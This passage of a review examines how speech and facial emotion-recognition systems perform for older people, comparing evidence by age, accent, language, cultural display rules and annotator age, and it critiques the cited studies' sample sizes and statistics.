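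| Training recordings | English, older | English, adults | Mandarin, older | Mandarin, adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested group only | 55.1 | 70.3 | 57.0 | 97.0 |
| Same language, other age group only | 40.4 | 27.7 | 26.7 | 14.6 |
| Same age group, other language only | 14.5 | 32.4 | 16.1 | 57.5 |
| Tested group plus other age group, same language | 67.0 | 75.5 | 59.9 | 97.0 |
| Tested group plus same age group, other language | 54.6 | 74.1 | 54.8 | 95.8 |
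| All recordings | 68.1 | 77.2 | 52.2 | 97.4 |

Two summary figures in the paper do not match these scores for each group. The paper gives an average of 57.3 for adding the other language, but the four scores average 69.8. It also reports a gain of about 17 for English adults from using all the recordings, but their scores rise by 7.

A model trained only on younger English-speaking adults scored 14.7 points lower on older people than one trained on older people. Training on both age groups raised the score by 11.8 points over training on older people alone. The same pattern held for older Mandarin speakers, though adding younger adults raised the score by only 2.9 points. This fits Wang's result for faces, where training on a mix of young and older people gave most of the benefit of training on older people.

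Changing the language lowered scores more than changing the age did. A model trained on older Mandarin speakers scored only 14.5 on older English speakers, and one trained on older English speakers scored 16.1 on older Mandarin speakers. Adding every recording helped older English speakers most but lowered the score for older Mandarin speakers by 4.8 points. The training data had only 200 clips of older Mandarin speech, and tens of thousands of other clips may have outweighed them. *SER_AMPEL* found a similar problem in Italian, with a model trained on English-speaking adults reaching an F1 of 32% on older people's speech.

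The English results rest on very few older voices. One of the three sources is the Toronto Emotional Speech Set, which *Speech Emotion Recognition Using MFCC Features and LSTM-Based Deep Learning Model* (2026) describes as two actresses each speaking 200 words in seven emotions. BiMotion's older portion of that set has 1,399 clips, almost exactly the 1,400 that one actress recorded, so all of them come from one woman. She accounts for 500 of the 1,153 test clips. Another 300 come from the six actors over 60 in CREMA-D, the collection of acted speech that Gasparini and Grossi used. About 69% of the test clips therefore come from seven people.

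The same woman's voice also makes up almost half of the older training clips but appears in none of the younger adults' clips. Part of the 14.7-point difference may therefore come from training and testing on the same voice, like the jump from 44% to 85% for the Italian actors. The adult and older recordings come largely from different collections, so a change of microphone or acting style could also lower the score. The 97% for Mandarin-speaking adults, on a single acted collection, shows how easy some of these tests are.

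Cahyawijaya and colleagues then tested whether related languages help each other. They recorded 11 Cantonese speakers saying ten everyday sentences in six emotions.

| Training recordings | F1 on Cantonese |
|---|---|
| Cantonese only | 45.3 |
| Cantonese and Mandarin | 51.6 |
| Cantonese and English | 43.6 |
| Cantonese, Mandarin and English | 47.6 |

The paper concludes that Mandarin helps because it is closer to Cantonese than English is. The differences are small for a test of 231 clips, where chance alone could move a score by about 6 points either way. Each speaker's clips divide exactly into 30 for training, 9 for validation and 21 for testing, which suggests that every test voice was also in the training data. The experiment gives some evidence about related languages but none about older Cantonese speakers. The paper's description of the experiment mentions them, but none of the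 speakers was an older person.

### Audits by age since 2025

Newer work has mostly audited finished models, and it gives no clear picture of how well they work for older people. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (Borre, Wold and colleagues, 2025), a Danish study, found no significant difference between teenagers and adults over 55, but it had only 12 people in each group.

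Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, found a moderate age effect, mostly in the form of larger errors for younger speakers. They retrained two speech models, HuBERT and WavLM, on CREMA-D, then fitted a small network to predict the errors from each speaker's age group, sex, race and ethnicity. In both models, the age weights were positive for five of the six emotions, meaning larger errors for speakers aged 20 to 35 than for everyone else, and negative only for fear. The largest positive age weight was 0.071, while the largest weight for sex was 0.180.

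This is weak evidence about people in care. Only six of the 91 actors were over 60, so "everyone else" consists largely of people between 36 and 59. Ogunnubi and colleagues also did not keep speakers separate when they split the clips into training and test sets, so the models had probably been trained on most of the test voices. A model trained on an older actor's voice depends less on general patterns in how older people sound.

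Speech language models are general-purpose models that respond to speech, and companies could use them in companion robots instead of a separate emotion classifier. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, audited OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live with synthetic voices. They used a speech generator to read 120 sentences in ten styles, such as cheerful, sad and fearful, and in 24 voices, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and four accents. Every voice therefore said the same words in the same styles, which is not possible with recordings of real people.

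When the models answered questions about what they had heard, accuracy differed between age bands by 3.2 points for OpenAI's model and 2.5 points for Google's. The differences between accents were larger. But this task tests whether a model understood the words, and a model can do that well and still misjudge an older person's mood. Shamsaie and Modarressi report results for recognising speaking style, which is closer to emotion, only by gender. Both models did better on female voices, by 6.2 and 5.1 points.

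The synthetic voices may not age as real ones do. A generator asked for an older adult's voice produces a learned approximation, which may lack the pauses, breathiness and weak projection that trouble classifiers. Shamsaie and Modarressi checked the age bands on real conversations and placed 83% of speakers within one band of their true age. If they used the same three bands, this is a weak check, because always answering "middle-aged" would score 100%. Their clips already include every style in every age band, so they could score style recognition by age without new recordings. A test with real speakers over 75, each recorded in several moods, would be much stronger.

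## Accent, dialect and language

How a voice sounds also depends on where a person grew up and which languages they learned. Studies often merge three situations that cause different errors. For example, a German care home might use software trained on standard German. One resident speaks Turkish, so both the words and the melody of speech are absent from the training data. Another speaks Bavarian, a regional dialect with its own vocabulary and intonation. A third speaks standard German with a Turkish accent, so the words match the training data but the rhythm and melody may not. Most experiments train software on one language and test it on another, which covers only the resident who speaks Turkish.

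### Pitch and intonation

Speakers use pitch, loudness and speed to express emotion, but also to ask questions, stress words and contradict people. *Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (Han, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of questions, negations and statements of expectation in the dialect of Tianjin, a city in northern China, spoken with no deliberate emotion. Native speakers judged that the negations resembled anger and the expectations resembled happiness, so the researchers used them as stand-ins for those emotions. Software that made the same association could mistake a Tianjin speaker's negation for anger.

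Six Chinese listeners chose the expected label for 67.5% of the clips in the Tianjin dialect. Six German listeners who had never learned Chinese scored 29.2%, about the same as guessing, but they scored 82.6% on emotional speech in Mandarin, slightly better than the Chinese listeners. Recognizing emotion well in a standard language therefore doesn't guarantee recognizing it well in one of its dialects. However, the Tianjin clips are a poor substitute for real emotion, and the researchers tested only people on them, not software.

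In a tone language such as Mandarin, pitch also carries word meaning. The syllable "ma" means "mother" with a high, level pitch and "horse" with a dipping one, so speakers have to express emotion without losing these distinctions. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (Geng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared emotional speech in Chinese, German and English. Across the three languages, angry speech was 4.8 semitones higher in pitch than neutral speech and happy speech was 4.6 semitones higher, while sad speech did not differ reliably from neutral.

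Happy speech had the highest average pitch in Chinese, while angry speech had the highest in German and English. Emotion still changed pitch reliably in Chinese, so software can use pitch to recognize emotion in a tone language, but software trained on German recordings may rank the emotions by pitch in the wrong order for Chinese. The comparison is rough because one male actor supplied all the German speech, and the recordings differ in style as well as language.

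Geng and colleagues report that language and gender together explain 86% of the variation in average pitch that remains after accounting for emotion, and gender explains almost all of that. Their estimates imply that gender accounts for about 75% of the total variation, emotion for 8% and language for 4%, with the rest unexplained.

Individuals also differ in how they express emotion through prosody. Pol van Rijn and Pauline Larrouy-Maestri (2023), in *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions to speech prosody*, analysed a large collection of recordings in which speakers tried to convey particular emotions. Statistical models predicted the recordings better when the link between emotion and prosody could vary by country, language, sex and individual than when it was universal. This variation also contributed more to the predictions than the shared link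 did.

This limits what a personal baseline can do. Subtracting an older woman's usual pitch corrects for a voice that is always low, but it doesn't help if she lowers her voice in anger and the speakers in the training data raised theirs.

### Training in one language and testing in another

A developer chooses the language of the pretrained speech model and, separately, the language of the emotion-labelled clips used to adapt it. Han and colleagues varied both. They took one model pretrained on Chinese and another pretrained on German, and trained a small classifier on top of each with 1,600 clips of angry, happy, neutral and sad speech. They then tested the classifiers on new clips, where random guessing would score 25%.

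| Speech model pretrained on | Emotion clips in | Accuracy on Chinese | Accuracy on German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | 91.4% | 62.8% |
| German | German | 52.2% | 98.9% |
| German | Chinese | 84.2% | not tested |
| Chinese | German | not tested | 98.5% |
| Chinese listeners | – | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| German listeners | – | 82.6% | 91.7% |

The language of the emotion clips mattered far more than the language of pretraining. On Chinese speech, replacing the Chinese-pretrained model with the German one lowered the score by 7 points, and replacing the Chinese emotion clips with German ones lowered it by another 32. In the BiMotion tests, scores also fell more when the language changed than when the age group changed. For the virtual coach, whose speech model was trained only on English, the pretraining may therefore be a smaller problem than a shortage of labelled emotional speech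 from older people in Spanish, French and Norwegian.

The drop from one language to another is probably exaggerated. All the German clips come from one actor, so the 98.9% comes from training and testing on the same voice. Changing the language also changed the speaker, studio and acting style. More elaborate training methods raised the cross-language scores, but only to 70.7% on German and 58.5% on Chinese.

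Han and colleagues suggest that speech models are tied to a language because they store information about words and their meanings along with the sound. People's accuracy fell less than the software's when the speech was in a foreign language. The German-trained model labelled 48% of angry Chinese clips as happy and 23% of neutral ones as sad, so in a care home it could miss anger and wrongly report sadness.

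Developers may generate labelled recordings where real ones are scarce. *Nuha-Speech* (2026) synthesised 20,000 emotional clips for its Arabic speech model, using eight synthetic voices for each of four emotions and a setting that exaggerates the style. It used real recordings of 17 Arabic dialects only to train the model to identify dialects. A model trained this way may learn what sadness sounds like in synthetic speech, and a sad older person from Cairo or Casablanca may sound quite different.

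### Transcription errors and text-based emotion models

Some systems transcribe speech and pass the text to a model that reads emotion from the words. Researchers measure transcription errors with the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. This rate is only loosely related to whether the transcript preserves the speaker's emotion. If a resident says "I am not happy here" and the system misses "not", the word error rate is only 20% but the meaning is reversed. By contrast, five misheard place names might make no difference to the emotion.

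Even with a perfect transcript, a text model can misclassify emotion in an unfamiliar dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared emotion models on African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and General American English, drawing on 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area. African American annotators fluent in AAVE supplied the reference labels for tweets with many of its features. One popular model, SpanEmo, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in General American English and 60% of those in AAVE.

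Training on the dialect helps somewhat. In *A Novel Dialect-Aware Framework for the Classification of Arabic Dialects and Emotions* (2025), a text classifier that took the dialect into account was 4 to 5 points more accurate than a general one on both Egyptian and Gulf Arabic. Neither study used speech, so their results show that a text model could add its own errors to those from transcription, but not how often a voice system makes such mistakes.

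### Tests of emotion recognition by accent

None of the recent audits described here measures how accurately software recognises emotion in older people with different accents. Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023) note in *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models* that developers usually evaluate emotion models on a few datasets per task. Accented older speakers are rare in such datasets. In its summary of known speech biases, *CO-VADA* (2025) lists accent and dialect errors for speech recognition but gives gender as its example for emotion recognition.

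Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a bias that could affect older people with accents. In *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases*, they compared how close different groups' speech was to pleasant and unpleasant speech in the features learned by 16 English speech models. In 15 of the models, US accents were closer to pleasant speech than foreign accents were. Younger voices were also closer than older ones in 15 models. The speakers in both comparisons read the same paragraph, so the words could not cause a difference.

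Slaughter and colleagues then trained emotion recognisers on top of these models. In 66 of 96 comparisons, covering six kinds of group, the recogniser also predicted more pleasant emotion for the favoured group, compared with about 48 expected by chance. An older person with a foreign accent is in the less favoured group for both age and accent, but the study did not test that combination. It also measured which group received more pleasant predictions, not whether the predictions were correct.

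Shamsaie and Modarressi came close to a direct test by using synthetic voices that combine age bands with four accents (General American, Indian, Spanish and Mandarin), but they do not report speaking-style results by age or accent. Even those results would be weak evidence, because each combination of age band and accent has only two voices.

### The Danish study

Borre and colleagues recorded 12 teenagers aged 15 to 19 and 12 adults aged 55 to 82, all native Danish speakers, saying "It is time to get ready" in English and in Danish while trying to sound happy, sad, angry or calm. Each person made 16 recordings. A model trained on English podcasts placed each recording on a map of valence and arousal, and the researchers measured its distance from the target for the intended emotion. A smaller distance means a more accurate result.

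Borre and colleagues found no significant difference between the age groups, but with only 12 people in each group, they could easily have missed one. With groups of that size, a standard two-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations. The last column of the table shows how large that is for each comparison, based on the standard deviations they report.

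| Language and emotion | Teenagers, mean distance | Adults 55+, mean distance | Difference | Smallest difference likely to be detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, angry | 0.504 | 0.590 | +0.086 | 0.23 |
| English, calm | 0.409 | 0.465 | +0.056 | 0.17 |
| English, happy | 0.472 | 0.527 | +0.055 | 0.24 |
| English, sad | 0.396 | 0.372 | −0.024 | 0.17 |
| Danish, angry | 0.472 | 0.435 | −0.037 | 0.20 |
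| Danish, calm | 0.492 | 0.470 | −0.022 | 0.14 |
| Danish, happy | 0.568 | 0.590 | +0.022 | 0.25 |
| Danish, sad | 0.285 | 0.372 | +0.087 | 0.17 |

The study was likely to detect an age gap only if the older adults' average distance was at least 28% to 60% larger than the teenagers', depending on the emotion and language. For angry speech in English, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.08 to +0.25, so the results are compatible both with no age gap and with older people's anger being 50% farther from the target than teenagers'.

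Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

n = 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between speakers and δ is the difference to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detection, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. Detecting the observed difference for angry English speech would take about 80 people per group. Recording each person more often would help only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

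In their example, word error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across speakers, and detecting a 10-point gap between groups takes about 35 speakers per group. If emotion recognition accuracy varied as much between people, a study with 12 speakers per group would probably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more, which is larger than any age gap Wang measured for faces.

The study may also have found little difference between the groups because the software did not work well for either. In the researchers' pilot study, the targets for happy, angry and sad were 0.50 from the centre of the map, and the target for calm was 0.63 from it. If the study kept those positions, a program that always returned the centre would be an average of 0.53 from the targets. The software's averages were only slightly better, at 0.45 to 0.49.

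Borre and colleagues also report no significant effect of language, though their tables compare only age groups. Averaged over the four emotions, the teenagers' distance was 0.45 in both languages, and the adults' was 0.49 in English and 0.47 in Danish. Everyone spoke English first for each emotion, so practice may have helped the Danish recordings. The English recordings are in effect a small test of the effect of a Danish accent, but the study had no native English speakers to compare them with.

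When the software detected no sound, for example because someone hesitated, it returned a position in the sad quarter of the map. This design fault would affect older people more if they pause longer before speaking. Some participants laughed while trying to sound angry, and the software classified the laughter as happiness.

### Speech recognition errors as indirect evidence

Researchers have tested how accent affects speech recognition much more often than how it affects emotion recognition. In Shamsaie and Modarressi's test on real recordings, a recogniser built on the speech model WavLM got 16.1% of words wrong for the accent it handled best and 28.7% for the worst. The commercial models they tested with synthetic voices also did worse on accented speech. OpenAI's model answered 93.8% of questions correctly for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones, and Google's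 answered 94.6% and 89.8%, so the share of wrong answers nearly doubled for both.

Pretraining on more languages may not solve this. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) tested models pretrained on English, on 53 languages or on French alone. All recognised English words less accurately when non-native speakers said them, and retraining the models for speech recognition barely changed the gap. However, the researchers trained and tested every recogniser on English, so the results provide little evidence about accents in Danish or Arabic.

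The evidence on age is less consistent. In the same study, the models performed best on adults aged 42 and over and worst on children aged 9 to 16, but *CO-VADA* cites work that found more errors for older voices than for those of other adults. Herron, Richard and colleagues found similar disagreement across the literature and attribute much of it to comparing groups that differ in more than age or accent.

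In *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected voice commands from 593 people in the United States. The word error rate was twice as high for men as for women, but the men were also far more likely to be African American. There were fewer errors for non-native speakers than for native speakers, the reverse of what most studies find.

Few of these results apply to people in their eighties. A group aged 42 and over may consist mostly of people who are still working. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026) excluded everyone aged 55 to 100 because that group might be too varied. Among the remaining speakers, the gap in recognising individual speech sounds was larger between dialect groups (4.5% to 7.7%) than between children and adults (2.7% to 4.2%).

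Word error rates also can't substitute for emotion error rates. A system might mishear a Spanish-accented speaker's words but judge the tone of voice correctly, or get every word right but mistake unfamiliar intonation for irritation. A care provider can't estimate the result for an older person with an accent by adding the accent gap to the age gap, because the accent gap can vary with age. Herron, Richard and colleagues cite research on Dutch in which the difference in word errors between speakers from Flanders and the Netherlands was largest among children and teenagers and smallest among older adults.

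## Cultural display rules and the people who label emotions

Software can classify a face or voice correctly and still be wrong about what the person feels, because people don't always show their emotions. Every culture has norms about who may show which emotion to whom. The people who label the training data follow norms too, and these affect what they see in a face. The norms a care home resident learned may differ from those of both the people in the training data and the people who labelled it.

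### Display rules

Display rules are norms about showing emotion. *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (Ekman and Friesen, 1969) describes four things a rule can make a person do with an emotion: intensify it, weaken it, neutralise it by showing nothing, or mask it with the expression of a different emotion. Which rule applies depends on the social situation and on the person's role, age, sex and status, and families add rules of their own. In *Are facial expressions universal or culturally specific?*, Ekman recalls that he coined the term to explain why anthropologists such as Margaret Mead believed that expressions differ between cultures. In his view, people share the same basic expressions, and display rules can hide them.

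In a classic experiment that Friesen reported in 1972, American and Japanese participants watched distressing films of mutilation and sinus surgery. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022), in *A Half-Century Assessment of the Study of Culture and Emotion*, report that the two groups showed disgust, fear, sadness and anger in similar ways when they watched alone, but less so when an experimenter was in the room. With the experimenter present, the Japanese participants tended to cover negative feelings with a smile, according to Matsumoto (1990), in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in Display Rules*. Software that recognised every expression perfectly would have labelled some of these participants disgusted when they were alone and happy when the experimenter was there. In a care home, the software's label for a resident could similarly depend on whether a nurse or a daughter was in the room.

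This problem especially affects facial expression recognition. Ekman and Friesen argued that people control their faces better than their hands or feet, because other people watch faces and comment on them. They therefore expected people to deceive best with their faces and to reveal more of what they were hiding through their hands and legs. One of their examples is a depressed hospital patient who wants to be discharged and so has to hide sadness and act optimistic. A system that crops images to the face discards the parts of the body that such a patient controls least.

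A hidden emotion can still appear briefly on the face, in what Ekman and Friesen called a micro display. Ordinary expressions often last about half a second, but micro displays are so much shorter that untrained observers usually miss them. Software that analyses one photograph every few seconds would nearly always miss them too.

### How the rules differ between countries

Researchers mostly measure display rules by questionnaire. Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues (2005) created one in *Development and Validation of a Measure of Display Rule Knowledge*, with five responses to an emotion: express it as felt, show less of it, show more of it, qualify it (for example by adding a smile), or mask it. For *Mapping expressive differences around the world*, Matsumoto, Yoo and others surveyed more than 5,000 people in 32 countries and found that some rules were shared and others differed.

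*Emotion displays in media* reports that people in more individualist countries approved more of showing emotion. It also describes a meta-analysis by Van Hemert and others of 190 studies from 29 countries, which confirmed this and found that more democratic and stable countries allow more expression.

These surveys asked what people should do, which may differ from what they actually do. *Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions?* (Yeung, Lun and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people said they felt an emotion with how often they said they expressed it. It used data from 12,549 participants in 48 countries and regions, and repeated the analysis with 19,690 participants in 65. People were more likely to under-express negative emotions than positive ones. The size of the gap between feeling and expression was related to trust in society, the quality and fairness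 of institutions, and the United Nations' human development index, but not to individualism.

Yeung and colleagues considered two opposite explanations. People who trust one another might express themselves more freely, or people with reliable institutions might have less need to show anger or sadness because they can file a complaint or ask for help instead. If the second explanation is right, a care home resident who has always dealt with problems through official channels might calmly tell the nurse about a bad night, and software would record no distress.

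The Yeung results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that people in collectivist countries hide their feelings, and a developer who used that rule to correct for culture could make errors worse. But the evidence is self-reported, and people may misremember how often they showed an emotion. The participants in the first analysis also averaged 24.8 years old.

### Differences between generations

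Children know and use display rules by age six, according to Matsumoto and Wilson. Someone who is 85 in 2026 therefore learned them in the 1940s. If norms have changed since then, that person may still follow rules that younger people in the same country have dropped. An older resident who moved from Turkey to Germany as an adult might follow rules that match neither country's current ones.

There is little direct evidence on how display rules or the people who label emotions affect recognition for older people. The closest evidence on display rules comes from *Exploring Malaysian parents' and teachers' cultural conceptualization*, in which parents and teachers expected adolescents to tone down strong emotions out of respect for older people. This suggests that a person's expressions may depend on the age of whoever is present, but it doesn't show which rules older people follow themselves.

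Other studies compared the expressions of younger and older people who were reliving emotional events. Fölster and colleagues describe one with 32 each of young, middle-aged and older adults, in which the young showed more shame, contempt and joy, while the older people knitted their brows more. In another, with 80 each of young and older adults, the older people showed more anger, sadness, fear and interest. These results don't support the stereotype that older people are reserved.

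However, neither study measured the display rules themselves. Both also compared people born in different decades, so their results can't separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up at a different time. To do that, researchers would have to compare people who were the same age in different years, such as 75-year-olds filmed in 1990 and in 2025.

### Are facial expressions universal?

Display rules explain cultural differences only if people across cultures share some expressions, and psychologists dispute how much they share. This matters to developers because they could use a single model in every country if expressions meant the same thing everywhere.

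The case for universality began in the 1960s and 1970s, when people from many cultures judged photographs of six expressions similarly. Matsumoto and Wilson describe further tests in which New Guinea highlanders who had had no contact with Western media recognised the expressions more often than chance. Americans also recognised the expressions that New Guineans posed in response to stories. Ekman (1993) reports that people agreed on which expressions fit events such as the death of a child, a fight or a meeting with friends.

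Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) pooled 97 studies in *On the Universality and Cultural Specificity of Emotion Recognition*. People recognised emotions across cultures better than chance, but they were about 9 percentage points more accurate when the person expressing the emotion came from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This in-group advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other. The 9-point advantage is about as large as the 8.6-point drop in human raters' accuracy on older faces in FACES.

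Matsumoto objected that a fair test has to show every group faces from every group, and that the faces have to use exactly the same muscles for each emotion. Elfenbein and Ambady replied that requiring the same muscles would remove what they were trying to measure, because they thought cultures express the same emotion in slightly different ways, like dialects of one language. Posed expressions from Quebec and Gabon fit this idea. According to *Emotion Norms, Display Rules, and Regulation in the Akan Society of Ghana*, the two groups posed fear, embarrassment and disgust similarly, but used different muscles for serenity, shame and contempt.

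Jack, Garrod and colleagues (2012) challenged universality more directly in *Facial Expressions of Emotion Are Not Culturally Universal*. They showed 15 Western and 15 East Asian participants 4,800 computer-generated faces each, with random combinations of facial movements. Participants chose the emotion they saw, if any, and rated its intensity. The researchers used these answers to work out which movements each person associated with each emotion. Western participants associated a distinct set of movements with each of the six emotions. East Asian participants' sets overlapped between emotions, especially surprise, fear, disgust and anger, and they relied more on early movements around the eyes to judge intensity. The experiment measured what people expect an expression to look like, which may differ from the expressions they make.

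#### Expressions and feelings

Even if two cultures agree on what a scowl means, a scowling person may not be angry. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of more than 1,000 papers, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for anyone to infer the feeling from the face. Barrett has estimated that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl for other reasons, for example when they concentrate.

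If people scowl in 30% of their angry moments, software that detects every scowl still finds at most 30% of the anger. Most of its alerts could also be false. Suppose a resident is angry in 5 of 100 moments, scowls in 30% of those, and scowls in 5% of the other 95 because of concentration or bright light. The software reports 6.25 scowls on average, of which only 1.5 come from anger, a precision of 24%. The figures other than the 30% are invented, but most alerts will generally be false when an emotion is rare.

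Riediger, Studtmann and colleagues (2014), in *No smile like another*, note that people smile when they are sad or embarrassed, or to be polite, as well as when they are happy. The research they cite contradicts the common belief that a real smile crinkles the skin around the eyes and a false one doesn't. How a smile unfolds is a better clue, since spontaneous happy smiles tend to start and fade more slowly and move more smoothly than posed ones. Software that analyses single photographs can't use that information.

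#### Evidence from large collections of video

*Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used far more natural material, about 6 million videos from 144 countries. One neural network detected 16 kinds of facial expression, and others identified the context, such as a wedding or a sports event. The links between expressions and contexts were about 70% the same across 12 regions of the world.

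This is strong evidence that expressions are not arbitrary, but it doesn't answer Barrett's objection, because nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. People everywhere may smile at weddings partly because their display rules call for it. The network also learned its 16 categories from English-speaking raters in India, so it applied one group's reading of expressions to faces from around the world.

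Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) dealt with that last problem in *Deep Learning Reveals What Facial Expressions Mean to People in Different Cultures*. They had 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela imitate expressions from photographs and rate, in their own language, what each one conveyed. A neural network trained to predict these ratings from facial movements found 28 dimensions of expression. There was strong evidence that 21 were universal, and the others varied between cultures to different degrees. Some of the researchers worked for Hume AI, a company that sells emotion recognition software.

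A single face model could therefore often be right in several countries if its users want to know what an expression conveys to other people. The evidence that it would reveal what someone feels is much weaker. These studies also compared countries, not age groups within them, so they can't show whether 80-year-olds in Ethiopia and Venezuela are as similar to each other as younger people there are.

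### Where culture affects the software

Culture can affect a system's output through the expressions people make, the words for emotions and the raters' judgement. Expressions differ between cultures because of display rules and, if Elfenbein and Ambady are right, facial dialects.

Emotion words matter because a developer who sells software in several countries has to translate its labels. In *Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) searched 2,474 languages for words that cover two emotions, which suggest that speakers see those emotions as related. One Persian word covers both grief and regret, while a word in Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, covers grief and anxiety. The groupings varied widely between language families, but all the families separated emotions mainly by how pleasant and how activating they are.

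Scales of valence and arousal should translate better between languages than lists of emotions. But the two scales barely distinguish a frightened resident from an angry one, and care staff would respond differently to each. A project with recordings in several languages, such as the virtual coach tested in Spain, France and Norway, has to check that a label like "puzzled" means the same to annotators in each country.

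Raters from different countries can also choose the same emotion but disagree about its strength. According to *Emotion perception across cultures*, Americans consistently rate the same expressions of happiness, sadness and surprise as more intense than Japanese raters do, whatever the race or gender of the person shown. Some of this difference may arise because raters are judging foreigners. *American Japanese Cultural Difference in Intensity Ratings* (1989) describes an earlier study that used only photographs of white people, in which raters in Japan, Hong Kong and Indonesia rated some expressions as less intense than raters elsewhere did.

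In a hypothetical example, American raters give a sad face an average intensity of 5 out of 7, Japanese raters give it 4.4, and software alerts staff at 4.7. If one system learned from this face with the American ratings and another learned from it with the Japanese ratings, only the first would send an alert. Changing the network would not remove this difference, because it comes from the reference labels.

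Audits of face software, such as the one by Hosseini and colleagues, usually compare racial groups, which is a poor substitute for comparing cultures. A Korean born in Seoul and one born in Los Angeles would fall into the same group, although they may have learned different display rules. A better test would film spontaneous expressions by people from several countries and have raters in each of those countries label them. Researchers could then see whether accuracy depends on the person filmed, the rater or the match between them.

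### Older people as raters

If younger raters misread older faces, recruiting older raters may not solve the problem, because older people generally score lower than younger people at recognising emotions. Riediger and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 17 data sets in which older people did worse at recognising posed fear, anger and sadness, and slightly worse at surprise and happiness. Only disgust showed no reliable difference.

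Such tests may exaggerate the difference. Young adults' judgements determined which photographs went into the most common sets, and none of those photographs show old people. Most tests also offer happiness as the only positive answer, which makes it easy to choose. *Emotion Processing in Late Adulthood* (Meinhardt-Injac, Altvater-Mackensen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Cortes and others that used nine positive and nine negative emotions. The age groups differed on six of the positive emotions and eight of the negative ones, so older people's difficulty isn't limited to unpleasant expressions.

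Meinhardt-Injac and colleagues made a more balanced set of 72 photographs of younger and older women reliving happy, friendly, interested, sad, angry and bored moments. They asked 59 people aged 18 to 35 and 70 people aged 60 to 79 to rate how positive and how intense each expression was. Compared with the younger raters, the older raters judged negative expressions as less negative and positive ones as more intense. Both groups rated the younger women's emotions as more positive and more intense than the older women's.

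Replacing younger raters with older ones would change the labels but not necessarily make them more accurate. Software trained on the older group's ratings would probably report milder distress. Both groups saw less intensity in older faces, so neither group's ratings could correct that bias in the other's.

Older people also find it harder to recognise emotion in voices. Amartey, Chatterjee and Souza (2026), in *Relationship Between Dynamic Pitch Sensitivity and Vocal Emotion Recognition*, tested 32 people aged 55 to 88 on neutrally worded sentences that two speakers said in a happy, angry, scared, sad or neutral tone. Scores fell with age. The ability to tell rising from falling pitch helped to predict them, but measured hearing loss didn't. The paper also cites research showing that older listeners rely more on the words when words and tone conflict. An older annotator might therefore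 label "I'm fine" as calm when a younger one would hear sadness. However, some older people do as well as younger ones, so a project could select annotators with a short listening test instead of by age.

#### Do people read faces of their own age better?

The FACES ratings don't suggest that older raters are better at reading older faces, which might be a reason to recruit them even if they were worse overall. Wang reports that young, middle-aged and older raters all lost 8 to 9 points of accuracy on older faces.

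Fölster and colleagues' review lists 11 studies that checked whether observers did better with faces of their own age. Seven found no advantage and four found one under at least some conditions. The results depend on the material:

| Material | Studies | Some own-age advantage | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of posed expressions | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Video | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Five of the six photograph studies used FACES, so they are not independent evidence. Two of those five had identical numbers of young, middle-aged and older raters (52, 51 and 51) and probably used the same people. Those raters showed no own-age advantage when they chose one label from six, but they did for happiness and anger when they rated how strongly each emotion was present. The response format may therefore matter as much as who the raters are.

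In one video study, Riediger and colleagues recorded people smiling at funny films, while being falsely accused of something, and on request, then checked their feelings against their own reports. This is unusually good evidence because the reference labels come from what people reported feeling, not from observers' judgments.

In the first experiment, all the smiling people were young, and younger raters identified the feelings behind the smiles more accurately than older raters did. The second experiment used happy and posed smiles from 16 younger and 16 older people, with 48 younger and 49 older raters. Younger raters were again more accurate, but the difference was smaller for older people's smiles, and older raters did better with older people's smiles than with younger people's. Both groups of raters were more likely to see happiness in an older person's smile than in a younger person's.

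Raters may therefore have an own-age advantage for moving, spontaneous expressions, the kind a camera in a care home would record. The advantage narrowed the difference between older and younger raters but did not reverse it, so older raters alone would not produce the best labels. The other video studies were small. One had only 30 observers, all women, and another found an advantage only for younger observers and only when the sound was on.

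Annotators' contact with older people may matter as well as their age. In one study listed by Fölster and colleagues, people who spent more time with their own age group were worse at recognising the expressions of the other group. Care staff who see older people every day might be better annotators than students, though the study didn't test this. Familiarity wouldn't remove every bias, however. In another study they list, 39 younger and 24 older observers watched videos of pain patients and attributed more pain to the older patients, even when the patients were posing or felt no pain.

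### AI models that answer as an older person

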